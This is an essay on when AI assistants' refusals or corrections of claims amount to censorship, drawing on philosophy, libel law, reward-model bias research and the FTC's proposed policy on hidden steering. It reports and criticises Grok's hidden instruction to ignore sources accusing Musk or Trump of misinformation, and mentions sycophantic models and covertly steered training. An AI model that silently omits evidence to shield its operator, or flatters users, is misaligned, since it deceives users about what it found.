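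The benefit also depends on the developer's stated confidence being accurate. If the developer claims to be 95% sure but is right only 85% of the time, about 150 of every 1,000 refused claims are true, and readers who trust the figure will dismiss them too quickly.

### Declining to assert a claim but reporting the case for it

If someone had asked an assistant in March 2021 whether COVID-19 was man-made, it could have replied, "I don't think the evidence supports that, but here is why some people suspect it." Joshi's burden mostly doesn't apply to this reply, because the burden comes from blocking evidence and the assistant has passed the evidence on. The assistant doesn't need to believe the claim is false, since a lack of good evidence is reason enough not to assert it.

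| What the assistant does | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Declines to assert the claim and reports the case for it | Grounds for thinking that the evidence doesn't support asserting it |
| Calls the claim false and reports the case for it | Enough evidence to justify believing that it is false |
| Discusses the claim but withholds one argument | Grounds for thinking that the argument fails, that many users would fall for it, and that they would lose little else |
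| Refuses to discuss the claim or the evidence for it | More than knowledge that it is false, or a separate justification based on harm |

Facebook, in the last row, was also removing other people's posts. A scientist who wrote there that the virus might be man-made could lose the post and eventually the account. When a chatbot declines to assert the same thing in its own voice, what other people wrote about it stays up and still reaches their readers, and researchers have the same reasons to investigate as before.

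The burden returns if the assistant reports the case badly. A summary that gives the version-number argument but leaves out what serious scientists had said would pass the mention test on a quick reading but hide the best evidence from users. Reporting the case fairly is therefore as important as reporting it at all. A reasonable check is whether someone who believes the claim would accept the summary of their reasons.

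A fair report may still discourage people from looking further. Before the February rule, Facebook had dealt with many false posts by adding warning labels and showing the posts to fewer people. Rosen wrote that when people saw a label in March 2020, they did not go on to view the post 95% of the time. Without a figure for similar unlabeled posts, nobody can tell how much of this the labels caused. But if a label or an assistant's "probably false" does turn most readers away, the evidence reaches fewer people even though the company has hidden none of it.

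Joshi thinks censorship is easier to justify when its effects are local, as when a book club for mystery novels bans talk of quantum physics. The effects are also local when a museum's chatbot discusses only paintings, but not when a general assistant used by hundreds of millions of people refuses a claim, especially if its competitors learned from the same sources and refuse the same claims. Joshi also counts social norms as censorship when they punish people enough for disputing a claim. Several assistants don't create such a norm by declining to assert something while reporting the case for it, though they might come closer if they also ridiculed people for asking about it.

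Facebook could reverse its rule with an announcement, but an AI model trained in February 2021 to call the man-made theory debunked might still have done so in June, unless its developer had retrained it, changed its instructions or let it search the web. The developer would then be enforcing a judgement it no longer held. It would help if the assistant gave a date along with its confidence, because a user who read "as of February 2021, health authorities had rejected this" would know to check for later changes.

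## Why the line is harder to draw for subjective claims

When a user asks where COVID-19 came from, an assistant can help by dating its answer and stating its confidence, because later evidence could settle the question. Doing so does little for a user who wants the assistant to write that Margaret Thatcher was a bad prime minister. Historians could read every archive from the 1980s and still disagree, because some care more about inflation and others about mining towns.

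The claim about the virus is objective, meaning that its truth doesn't depend on the attitudes of the person who makes or judges it. The claim about Thatcher is subjective, meaning that its correctness seems to depend on someone's values, tastes or attitudes. This difference supports a simple argument:

1. Correcting a claim requires a standard that doesn't depend on the corrector's preferences.
2. Objective claims have such a standard.
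3. Subjective claims don't.
4. So refusing or contradicting a subjective claim cannot be a correction.

Without an independent standard for judging a claim, "correcting" someone would only mean replacing their opinion with one's own. But it is doubtful that subjective claims never have such a standard, and philosophers disagree about it.

Even if the argument works, not every refusal of a subjective claim is censorship. An assistant that keeps quiet about its own view of Thatcher but writes a good essay for either side isn't suppressing anything. If it won't write the essay, whether that is censorship under Messina's definition depends on the developer's reason. The argument rules out only the defence that the refusal made the assistant more accurate.

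### Auditing value claims

The audit that sorted claims into four groups can't be used on value claims, because the auditor would first have to label each one true or false. An auditor who dislikes Thatcher might label "Thatcher was a bad prime minister" as true. The results would then measure how closely the assistant's politics match the auditor's.

An auditor can still measure whether an assistant treats both political sides alike. Suppose the auditor asks for harsh paragraphs about 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing leaders, and the assistant writes 45 of the first set and 20 of the second. The gap of 50 percentage points could come from favouritism or from differences between the lists. If the right-wing list included several kings whom the law protects from insult, the assistant may have been reacting to that legal protection. Matching the lists also takes political judgement, such as deciding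 which left-wing leader is a fair counterpart for Thatcher.

As with factual claims, asking for one paragraph on each side of the same question, here for and against Thatcher, avoids having to match different questions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* uses its left-right comparisons to train models as well as to score them. But people don't always want equal treatment. An assistant that argued for slavery as readily as against it would get a perfect score. Someone has to decide which questions are open enough to deserve equal treatment, and that decision is itself a value judgement.

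An assistant that refused all hundred paragraphs would score just as well, so disclosing the rule behind a refusal matters more here than it does for factual claims. If the assistant says "I don't write attacks on politicians," the user at least knows the rule and can go elsewhere.

### Disagreement without a mistake

*Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) describes two people who know the work of Matisse and Picasso well. Olivia believes Matisse is better, and Felicity believes he isn't. It seems neither has made a mistake and neither would improve matters by changing her mind. Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither is at fault.

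There is a short proof that this can never happen:

1. It is a mistake to believe something that isn't true.
2. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something that isn't true.
3. If Matisse isn't better, Olivia does.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

Anyone who finds both the story and the proof convincing has to give up some belief. The table lists the main options and what each would imply for an assistant that told Olivia she was wrong.

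| View | What is going on between Olivia and Felicity | What the assistant would be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | One of them is wrong, though perhaps nobody can find out which | Making a claim that could be true but that it may have no way to support |
| Indexical relativism | Each is describing her own preferences, so they don't really disagree | Contradicting Olivia about what she likes |
| Expressivism | Each is expressing an attitude, which is neither true nor false | Expressing a rival attitude |
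| Kölbel's relativism | Each believes something true from her own perspective | Making a mistake about Olivia's perspective, unless Matisse really is no better by her own standards |

Kölbel objects that plain realism does not account for how differently people treat different subjects. When two people disagree about how many chairs are in a room, they assume that somebody has miscounted and they count again. People don't do this when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. Some philosophers reply that both people can be blameless even though one of them believes something false. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends a view of this kind, on which each person has followed the rules for forming beliefs. Kölbel finds it puzzling that somebody with all the relevant facts and no errors of reasoning could still arrive at a falsehood. That is a fair worry about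 whether sardines are tasty, but less of one for claims about prime ministers, since nobody has all the relevant facts about them.

Indexical relativists think that "Matisse is better" means something like "I prefer Matisse". Kölbel imagines believing both on Monday, studying the paintings on Tuesday, and deciding on Wednesday that Matisse isn't better after all. It would then be natural to say that Monday's belief "Matisse is better" was false but Monday's belief "I prefer Matisse" was true, which makes no sense if they were the same belief.

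Expressivists have trouble answering the proof. The philosopher A. J. Ayer thought value judgements only express feelings and so can't contradict each other, which would mean Olivia and Felicity aren't disagreeing. Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, want value judgements to obey ordinary logic. But then Kölbel can restate the proof without mentioning truth, using only the principle that if Matisse isn't better, it is a mistake to believe that he is.

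Kölbel prefers to say that the same claim can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's, much as "it is raining" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. On this view, a person makes a mistake when they believe something that isn't true from their own perspective. The number of chairs in a room is the same from everyone's perspective, but whether a food is delicious can vary, and children learn this as they learn to talk. An adult will correct a child who miscounts the chairs, but not one who finds chocolate ice cream delicious when the adult doesn't.

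This kind of relativism still leaves room for correction. Correction needs a standard independent of the corrector's preferences, and the user's own perspective is such a standard. In another of Kölbel's examples, Bob thinks that Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling, but only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. A photograph might show Bob that he was wrong by his own standards. Similarly, if a user who hates long films calls a four-hour film ideal for the evening, an assistant could tell them how long it is. But the developer's own taste in films would not give the assistant grounds for correcting anyone.

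A poll of critics would not help much either. *Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to change its mind. If that is right, telling Olivia that most critics prefer Picasso gives her no reason to reconsider, unless the critics have noticed something in the paintings that she missed.

### When a moral claim might be true

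The argument that an assistant cannot correct a subjective claim is easier to make about taste than about morality. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks, and "Slavery was wrong" is a good candidate. If they are right, the claim only seemed to depend on people's attitudes, and an assistant that contradicts a user who defends slavery could be correcting a false claim.

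Cohnitz and Marques note in *Disagreements* that philosophers have argued that if people can disagree faultlessly about a subject, there are no objective truths about it. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues, however, that moral realism is compatible with faultless moral disagreement, as long as "faultless" describes how people formed their beliefs and not whether the beliefs are true. Two thoughtful people could then reasonably disagree about euthanasia even though one of them is wrong.

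But moral realism only helps a developer who can tell which moral claims are true. On slavery, a realist can point to the suffering it caused, the false beliefs about race that its defenders relied on, and the failure of their arguments. On Thatcher, a realist might think there is a right answer but admit that nobody is in a position to say what it is. So the argument fails if it covers every value claim, but it holds for the ones that people most often accuse chatbots of suppressing.

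### Words with no agreed use

Some arguments about value depend on a word that each side uses differently. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a bowling championship with no points and no judges, in which "the champions" are whoever plays the game best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their own team the champions and try to persuade the other teams' supporters to agree. They all admire the same earlier team and think their own side plays in its spirit, but they value different parts of its play.

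Gallie thinks that "art", "democracy", "social justice" and "a Christian life" work roughly like this. An essentially contested concept meets seven conditions:

1. It credits someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
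5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and uses the word against theirs.
6. All sides trace their use back to an example whose authority they accept.
7. Their competition plausibly helps to keep the achievement alive or improve it.

The last two conditions separate these concepts from mere confusion, in which people use one word for two things and could stop arguing once they noticed this.

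Democracy, for example, may mean mainly that a majority can choose and remove the government, that every citizen has an equal chance of reaching high office, or that citizens take an active part in politics at all levels. Suppose a user asks for an essay arguing that a country with fair elections and very little public participation isn't a real democracy. An assistant that "corrected" this by pointing to the elections would be imposing one view of which meaning matters most. If the essay said that the country had never held an election, the assistant could properly correct that.

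Such disputes are more than clashes of taste. Gallie argues that they rest on "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence", even though no argument will end them. In his bowling example, a brilliant game by the fast bowlers may win over a wavering supporter of another team, while that team's loyal supporters can see its merit without changing sides. An assistant can therefore tell a user that an argument about democracy is weak, and why, without claiming to know the right use of the word. But Gallie also accepts that behind these disputes lie differences of attitude that nobody can justify logically, and the assistant has no independent standard for judging those.

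Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as contested would take their opponents' arguments more seriously, but feared that some would give up on persuasion and turn to force. A chatbot can fail differently, by deflecting a question with only the statement that "people define democracy differently". That statement is a useful start if the chatbot goes on to give the definitions and the reasons for them.

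### Objective, verifiable and agreed on

People often treat "subjective", "unprovable" and "controversial" as the same thing. A claim can have any of these features without the others:

| Claim | Objective? | Verifiable now? | Widely agreed on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hammer and a feather fall together in a vacuum | Yes | Yes | Among physicists, though many other people get it wrong |
| Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died | Yes | No | No |
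| Human activity has caused most recent global warming | Yes | Yes | Among climate scientists, but not among voters everywhere |
| Slavery was wrong | Disputed by philosophers | Not by measurement | Yes |
| Thatcher was a bad prime minister | Apparently not | No | No |

A developer that treats every disputed claim as subjective will have its assistant give "both sides" on the cause of global warming, even though that is a factual question. If the developer instead assumes that widely held views are true, the assistant will "correct" any unpopular claim, as it would have corrected Galileo's in the early seventeenth century. When a claim is objective but still uncertain, the developer must also decide how sure it needs to be before the assistant corrects it.

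A small test by the American law firm ZwillGen, for *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), shows how easily agreement can be mistaken for objectivity. The firm asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. ChatGPT chose Franklin Roosevelt, Albert Einstein and Martin Luther King. Claude and Gemini both chose Roosevelt, King and Henry Ford, but in different orders.

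ZwillGen argues that none of these lists is wrong and none is objectively best. That seems right, although a list would be wrong if it included Gandhi, who wasn't American, or Abraham Lincoln, who died in 1865. Einstein is a borderline case because he became an American citizen only in middle age. Once such facts are settled, the answer depends on how much weight to give physics, cars or civil rights. All three chatbots named Roosevelt and King, but this doesn't show that a user who would leave either out is mistaken about a fact, since chatbots that learned from much the same books and web pages would tend to agree anyway.

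### "The policy was a cruel failure"

Most political sentences mix facts with judgements. Suppose a government stops paying pensioners' winter heating bills, and a user asks an assistant to write that the policy was a cruel failure. "Cruel" and "failure" are separate accusations, and each can be partly checked.

| Word | What someone could check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Failure" | The government said it would save 200 million a year and saved 40 million | Whether saving money is the right measure of success |
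| "Cruel" | 3,000 more pensioners went to hospital, and ministers had read a warning that this would happen | Whether knowingly accepting that harm was cruel |

If the policy had saved 250 million, the assistant could correct a user who thought it had missed its target. It could also correct the user's belief that 30,000 extra pensioners had gone to hospital if the real figure was 3,000. The user might then drop the word "cruel" or decide that 3,000 was bad enough to justify it. Either response could be reasonable, and the assistant would have no grounds for calling the second one false.

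An assistant can also attribute a subjective claim to the people who made it. "Critics called the policy cruel" is an objective claim that anyone can check by finding critics who did. An assistant can assert it without taking a position on the policy. But it doesn't mean the same thing as "The policy was cruel." It could be true even if the critics were being absurd, and false if the policy was cruel but nobody had complained. Attribution also doesn't give a user the fiery speech they wanted for a rally.

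The choice of whom to quote can imply a judgement. "Doctors called the policy cruel" and "the opposition called the policy cruel" may both be true, but the first is more damaging. An assistant that quotes doctors against one party's policies and politicians against the other's can favour a side without stating an opinion.

The same goes for the choice of facts. Suppose that hospital admissions among pensioners rose from 300,000 to 303,000. In one reply, 3,000 more pensioners went to hospital after the government cut their heating money. In another, admissions rose by 1% in the coldest winter for a decade. Both replies are true, but most readers would come away with opposite views of the policy. Any summary has to leave something out, so a single reply usually won't reveal a pattern, but an auditor could look for one by asking the system to summarise similar policies from rival parties.

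### What a libel court needs to know

American courts have long had to separate factual accusations from opinions, because people can sue over false statements that damage their reputations. In 1974, a high school wrestling match in Ohio ended in a brawl, and the state's athletic association punished the home team and censured its coach, Michael Milkovich. A court overturned the team's punishment after Milkovich testified. The next day, a sports columnist wrote that everyone at the match knew Milkovich had "lied at the hearing" after swearing to tell the truth.

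Milkovich sued, and the case lasted nearly 15 years. In a related case, Ohio's highest court decided that the column was opinion and therefore protected by the US Constitution. The court relied partly on the heading "TD Says" and on the column's place in the sports pages, which it called "a traditional haven for cajoling, invective, and hyperbole."

The US Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). It held that calling a statement an opinion doesn't protect it, since "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar". At least when someone sues the press over a subject of public concern, the statement must be provable as false. The Court contrasted a charge that a mayor is a liar, which could lead to damages, with a charge that the mayor "shows his abysmal ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin", which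 could not. The columnist's accusation was also provable as false, because a jury could compare what Milkovich told the association with what he told the court. The justices let the lawsuit continue without deciding whether Milkovich had lied.

This approach suits a chatbot fairly well. Adding "some might say" or "in my view" to a false accusation doesn't turn it into a harmless opinion, so a developer can still have its assistant correct the accusation. No one could prove anything in the Thatcher sentence false, so an assistant that refused to repeat it couldn't justify the refusal as a correction.

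The test, though, is whether a claim can be proved true or false, not whether it is objective. The Court acknowledged that its rules protect some speech that is "false, but unprovably so", because making publishers prove everything would deter them from publishing true statements. The same distinction separates claims that a developer's assistant can correct from claims where it can only say that the evidence is missing.

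An earlier case that the Court discussed shows the limits of attribution. A newspaper had accurately reported that people at public meetings called a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail". The developer lost the libel suit because, the Court had reasoned, even a careless reader would recognise the word as exaggeration and wouldn't think that the developer had committed a crime. So the paper did not win simply because it was quoting others. If an assistant writes that "critics call the minister a thief", readers may well think the critics are accusing the minister of actual theft.

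### Lies and wrongheaded opinions

Huemer (2022), in *When to Suppress Speech*, argues that a private body, such as a company or university, morally ought to suppress lies about objective fact, but not sincere opinions on public matters, however wrongheaded. It may also suppress personal insults, unless they bear on something of public interest. Calling a president a bad person is a legitimate part of debate, because voters need to judge their leaders' characters. The Thatcher sentence would clearly fall under this exception.

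Huemer finds five costs in suppressing opinions:

- The suppressor may well be wrong, since people are unreliable on controversial questions and overconfident about politics.
- People whose views are shut out keep them, and stop trusting the institution that shut them out.
- Those who remain get used to silencing opponents instead of answering them, and their own thinking gets worse.
- Cautious people avoid neighbouring subjects as well, because they can't tell exactly where the ban ends.
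- Liberal societies keep the peace partly by letting rivals try to persuade each other, and widespread suppression weakens that arrangement.

Censoring a claim does less harm when the claim is a lie. Huemer's example is QAnon, an anonymous writer who posed as a senior American official and described a secret ring of satanic child abusers. The story is almost certainly false, and its inventor won't feel silenced for a sincere belief.

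Huemer's case is persuasive about opinions, but it distinguishes lies from sincere statements rather than objective claims from subjective ones. Huemer defines a "lie" as a statement the speaker doesn't believe. The main example of a protected opinion is that immigration harms the economy, which is largely a factual claim and, in Huemer's view, a false one. A company following this advice would therefore leave many objective falsehoods alone because the people who spread them are sincere.

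Sincerity is hard for a chatbot to judge. A user who types "repeat after me" may believe the sentence, be testing the system, or plan to post it under many false names. Huemer advises treating doubtful speakers as sincere, but for a chatbot that would cover nearly everyone. Huemer is also too optimistic in thinking that a rule against lies is hard to abuse because people rarely accuse their opponents of not believing what they say. One of Huemer's own examples assumes that Donald Trump and his lawyers were lying about fraud in the 2020 election, an assumption many of Trump's supporters would reject.

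Huemer's historical examples are also selective. Huemer infers from cases such as the Church's campaign against sun-centred astronomy that people who suppress speech are almost never promoting the truth. These cases are well known because people remember the censors who turned out to be wrong, while hardly anyone writes about a forum that deleted a thousand worthless posts.

Some people would make an exception for views that are both dangerous and utterly unreasonable, such as white supremacy. Huemer replies that even white supremacists can change their minds. Derek Black, the godson of a prominent neo-Nazi, gave up white nationalism after a year or two of dinners and arguments with fellow students. Daryl Davis, a black musician, befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan and says he directly led 40 to 60 of them to leave. This evidence is anecdotal, as Huemer admits, and it concerns long personal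 friendships. It gives an assistant a reason to argue with a racist user, but not much reason to write the user's leaflets.

Huemer uses the term "semi-honest content" for material that falls between lies and honest opinions, such as the reply that mentions 3,000 pensioners and leaves out the cold winter. He would tolerate it and let others answer it, because the borderline cases are endless and most political writing probably misleads this way. That works on a public forum, where a rival can reply, but there is no rival in a private conversation with a chatbot, so the assistant has to supply the missing context itself.

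### Truthful training and a left lean

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by training its model only on plain facts, not on values. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues at MIT ran an experiment of this kind in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. They first tested three existing reward models that other developers had trained on people's preferences, and all three scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones.

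Preferences might explain that, so the researchers trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts, drawn from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that lead people into common errors, and simple statements written by other AI models. MIT News' *Study*, an article about the research, gives the location of the British Museum as an example of a truth and "The Danube River is the longest river in Africa" as a falsehood. The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, an open model, five times each on every set.

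They then had these models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. In a typical pair, one statement said that the government should heavily subsidise health care and the other that private markets are still the best way to make it affordable. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and fact set, the left-wing statements scored higher on average, and the larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strongest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions. On taxes and the death penalty, the right-wing statements did better.

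Many of the political statements in the experiment are about what a government *should* do, which facts about the Danube, for example, can't settle. The scores must therefore have come partly from something besides the facts in the training sets, so the experiment doesn't show that the truth is left-wing or that training for truth is partisan.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was that the fact sets contained political content. A search found such content in only about 2% of one set and under 1% of the others, and the lean appeared even after the researchers removed it. Some of what they removed was true but politically charged, such as a science question whose answer was that humans are the main cause of recent warming. The second explanation was that false statements and right-wing statements shared some habit of style, such as using "not" more often.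 A much simpler program that looked only at short runs of words showed a similar lean for the AI-written facts, but no clear match for the other three sets. Style may therefore explain part of the result. The researchers left open what explains the rest, and whether training for truth produces more of a lean than training for anything else.

Later research makes the original Pythia models a likelier source. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers traced the difference to the language models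 before any reward training. They didn't test Pythia or left-right politics, but Pythia could have passed on a political leaning in the same way.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) report in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that Pythia's training text leaned left. In a sample of about 175,000 documents, they classed 4.5% as left-leaning and 1.8% as right-leaning, a ratio of 2.55 to 1. Across the models they studied, the positions in the training text correlated strongly with the positions the models took, at 0.88 on average. For Pythia the correlation was 0.66, which could be due to chance because the model gave so many unusable answers. These correlations also don't prove that the training text caused the lean.

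Other explanations fit less well. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual aims of alignment training are not politically neutral and overlap heavily with left-leaning principles. That might explain the bias in reward models trained on human preferences, but it is harder to see how it explains the bias in one trained only on the locations of museums. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) also found an effect of size in *Large Means Left*. They put questions from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters to parties, to a range of language models, and the larger models leaned further towards left-wing parties. The language of the questions also affected the results.

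The Pythia models were small even in 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence of how today's assistants would score the same statements. Still, a developer that trains only for accuracy can't assume that its model's judgements are neutral, because training on facts can leave an existing lean in place, and fact-checking won't find it. Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what the training text contains, so that outsiders can trace a model's opinions to their likely source. They don't propose balancing the text, because giving every opinion equal room could mean including defences of Nazism.

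## How developers and governments draw the line in their rules

Developers write rules for how their assistants should handle disputed subjects because training a model on facts doesn't make it politically neutral. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long documents that explain what each company wants and why. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has relied more on the system prompts of its chatbot Grok, which it began publishing in May 2025. The table compares the October 2025 Model Spec, the January 2026 constitution and the prompts xAI published during 2025.

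| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | Be accurate and don't mislead, unless the user explicitly asks for a false statement | Never lie in Claude's own voice, or mislead people with statements that are technically true | Seek the truth, and don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims that have good support |
| Contested questions | Describe the main views fairly, giving more room to those with better support | Give balanced information in neutral words, and usually keep Claude's own opinion private | Look for sources from all sides, and assume that opinions in the media are biased |
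| One-sided text | Make the strongest case for a view without inventing facts | Make the strongest case for a view, in terms its supporters would accept | Grok may ignore a demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question |

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, an assistant should write an essay against Margaret Thatcher, or an equally good one in her favour, if asked. Under Grok's looser rule, a user who demanded a one-word verdict on her might get a balanced paragraph instead.

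OpenAI also forbids its assistant to steer users towards its own agenda, and counts refusing to discuss a controversial subject as a form of steering. Few developers say this so plainly. The same document prohibits political persuasion designed to manipulate a particular person or group, but allows a political speech for a general audience.

Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced answers on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. The cause of global warming is not such a question, so Claude should give the scientific answer, even to someone who won't like it. Anthropic also wants Claude to tell users when it is declining a task, though it need not always say why, and never to present deliberately weakened work as its best. If the training succeeds, these rules will prevent most soft suppression.

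xAI's instruction about the media is different in kind, because it tells Grok how far to trust certain sources before Grok has read them. A rule like this affects true and false reports alike, and an earlier instruction took the idea much further.

### Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, people asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X, the social network Elon Musk owns. The reasoning Grok displayed included one of its standing instructions: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Grok's developer, xAI, said on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk had played no part. xAI removed the instruction soon after users complained.

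The instruction fails the truth-sensitivity test, since Grok was supposed to ignore every source that made the accusation, however good its evidence. It also fails the symmetry test because it protected two people by name, the company's owner and the president he was then working for.

Unlike an ordinary ban, the instruction also let Grok discuss Musk, but it required Grok to leave out part of the evidence. Grok could then truthfully report that it had found little against him, as Marta could after consulting only the official archive. Comparing Grok's answers with one another wouldn't expose the omission if the same instruction shaped them all.

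This was censorship under Messina's definition if the employee wanted to protect Musk's reputation, because that would mean suppressing content in the company's interests. The employee may instead have thought the accusations were unreliable and been trying, clumsily, to make Grok more accurate. "Thought it would help" is too vague to show which reason is right, but the second is harder to believe, because many other people face unreliable accusations and the line didn't mention them.

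xAI deserves some credit for openness. Babuschkin said the company deliberately left its system prompts readable, and that is how users caught the line. But a person who read only Grok's answer had no sign that anything was missing.

### The FTC's case against hidden steering

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that investigated NewsGuard, wants to treat some hidden steering as a deceptive business practice. The FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy on 1 July 2026 after a 2-0 vote. The policy responds to a December 2025 order in which President Trump asked for a statement on state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". An order in July 2025 had already barred federal agencies from buying models whose accuracy is sacrificed to ideology.

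The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for public comment until 31 July, and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best answer the technology allows.
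2. Consumers believe this and rely on the answers.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other aim gives them a worse answer than it could have.
4. So the company may be deceiving them, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids.

The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" when someone asks a factual question. The user would be misled whether the developer was following its own politics, public pressure or a state law.

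There are three main exceptions. Hallucinations that come from the limits of the technology don't count, although Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that a company could still get into trouble for misstating how often they happen. Companies may also refuse to produce speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect, or restrict output for cybersecurity. Finally, a company can pursue almost any aim if it tells users clearly enough, which takes more than a line in the terms of service. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), another law firm, explains that the notice must be more prominent and persistent the further the aim departs from what users expect.

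Because of the exception for disclosure, the FTC is mostly regulating secrecy. If a company displayed a permanent banner saying that its assistant avoids criticism of the Chinese government, the assistant could keep refusing to discuss Liu Xiaobo without deceiving anyone about its aims. Users would be better off because they would know to look elsewhere, but the censorship would remain.

### What companies promise and what users expect

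Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, accepts much of the theory. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he agrees that AI companies are not exempt from consumer law, that motive is irrelevant, and that consumers deserve to know when a system has been designed for aims they wouldn't expect. But it is hard to show what a company promised.

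Some of the marketing the FTC quotes, such as "Meet your thinking partner," is what lawyers call puffery, an exaggeration that reasonable people don't take literally. Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, when an implied promise isn't evident from an advertisement, the agency needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers took the ad to make that promise. Sayyed thinks the agency should gather that evidence for each company instead of assuming that the whole industry made the same promise.

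The companies seem to promise different things. The campaign groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that, in the marketing the draft quotes, xAI promises "unfiltered answers" from Grok, while Anthropic says it trains Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Someone who chose Claude after reading that description has been told that accuracy isn't its only aim.

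Despite this objection, the FTC still has some good cases. If a company advertised "unfiltered answers" while telling its chatbot to ignore sources critical of its owner, it could hardly defend the claim as puffery, because "unfiltered", unlike "thinking partner", is specific enough to be false.

The FTC supports the second premise with a figure, also quoted by the law firm Steptoe, that consumers accept AI output without further checking more than 90% of the time. As Sayyed says, this may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about the system's training. They might expect a system that balances accuracy against safety, the law and good manners. The FTC concedes that systems often serve several aims at once and that consumers often expect this.

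Still, the FTC is right about many ordinary requests. TechFreedom (2026), an American technology policy group, quotes the agency's view that truth and accuracy are "in many cases implicit objectives" of what users ask. Someone who asks when Liu Xiaobo went to prison wants the right year without having to say so. A survey could test how far this expectation extends by asking users whether they expect an assistant to refuse a bomb recipe, and whether they expect it to hide accusations against its owner. If most said yes to the first and no to the second, the FTC would have a much better basis for treating the refusal and the concealment differently.

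### Worse than what?

To show that a user received a worse answer, the FTC needs something to compare it with. ZwillGen's lawyers object that no model has a neutral state to depart from, because developers have to choose examples, raters and instructions to get any useful assistant. In ZwillGen's view, developers make a model accurate by steering it.

The FTC can compare two versions of a system without calling either one neutral, so that objection doesn't defeat the third premise, though it is a good one against anyone who imagines an honest machine underneath the safety training. An investigator could delete the Grok instruction, ask the same questions and see what changed. Training is harder to test this way, since a developer can't easily remove one aim from a model shaped by thousands of ratings. But an investigator might find the aim in the company's instructions to its raters, and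 could ask what the company would have done without it, as Kagan suggests courts do with legislatures.

The exception for hallucinations is also harder to apply because developers decide, as ZwillGen points out, how readily a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose a company finds that customers prefer confident answers, so it trains its model to guess at birthdays more often. The extra false dates come partly from the limits of the technology and partly from the decision to please customers. The FTC's distinction works for a company that wants a particular falsehood, but less well for one that accepts more falsehoods to be more popular.

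Flattery raises a similar problem. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says OpenAI made a subjective editorial decision when it changed a model for being too sycophantic. ZwillGen asks whether a developer that trains a model to resist its users' biases is overriding what they want or giving them more accurate answers. Disagreeing clearly makes the reply more accurate when a user wrongly insists that a hammer falls faster than lighter objects in a vacuum. But nobody can measure how much accuracy is lost by agreeing with a user who wants to hear that they were right to leave their husband.

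The FTC itself says people use AI for relationships and spirituality, where there is often no single best answer. Sayyed would therefore limit the policy to things an investigator can check, such as whether a system followed the company's stated constraints, consulted the sources it named, or avoided data it was supposed to avoid. This limit is sensible because it would still cover an assistant that claimed to summarise the press about Musk but secretly skipped the critical articles, but would not let the FTC judge whether an essay about Thatcher was fair enough.

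### Reducing bias can make a system more or less accurate

Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that the FTC warned companies they may break the law by training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses. The FTC's position assumes that avoiding discrimination conflicts with being accurate. NCLC, an American consumer law centre, rejects that assumption in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* and says it ignores more than a decade of research.

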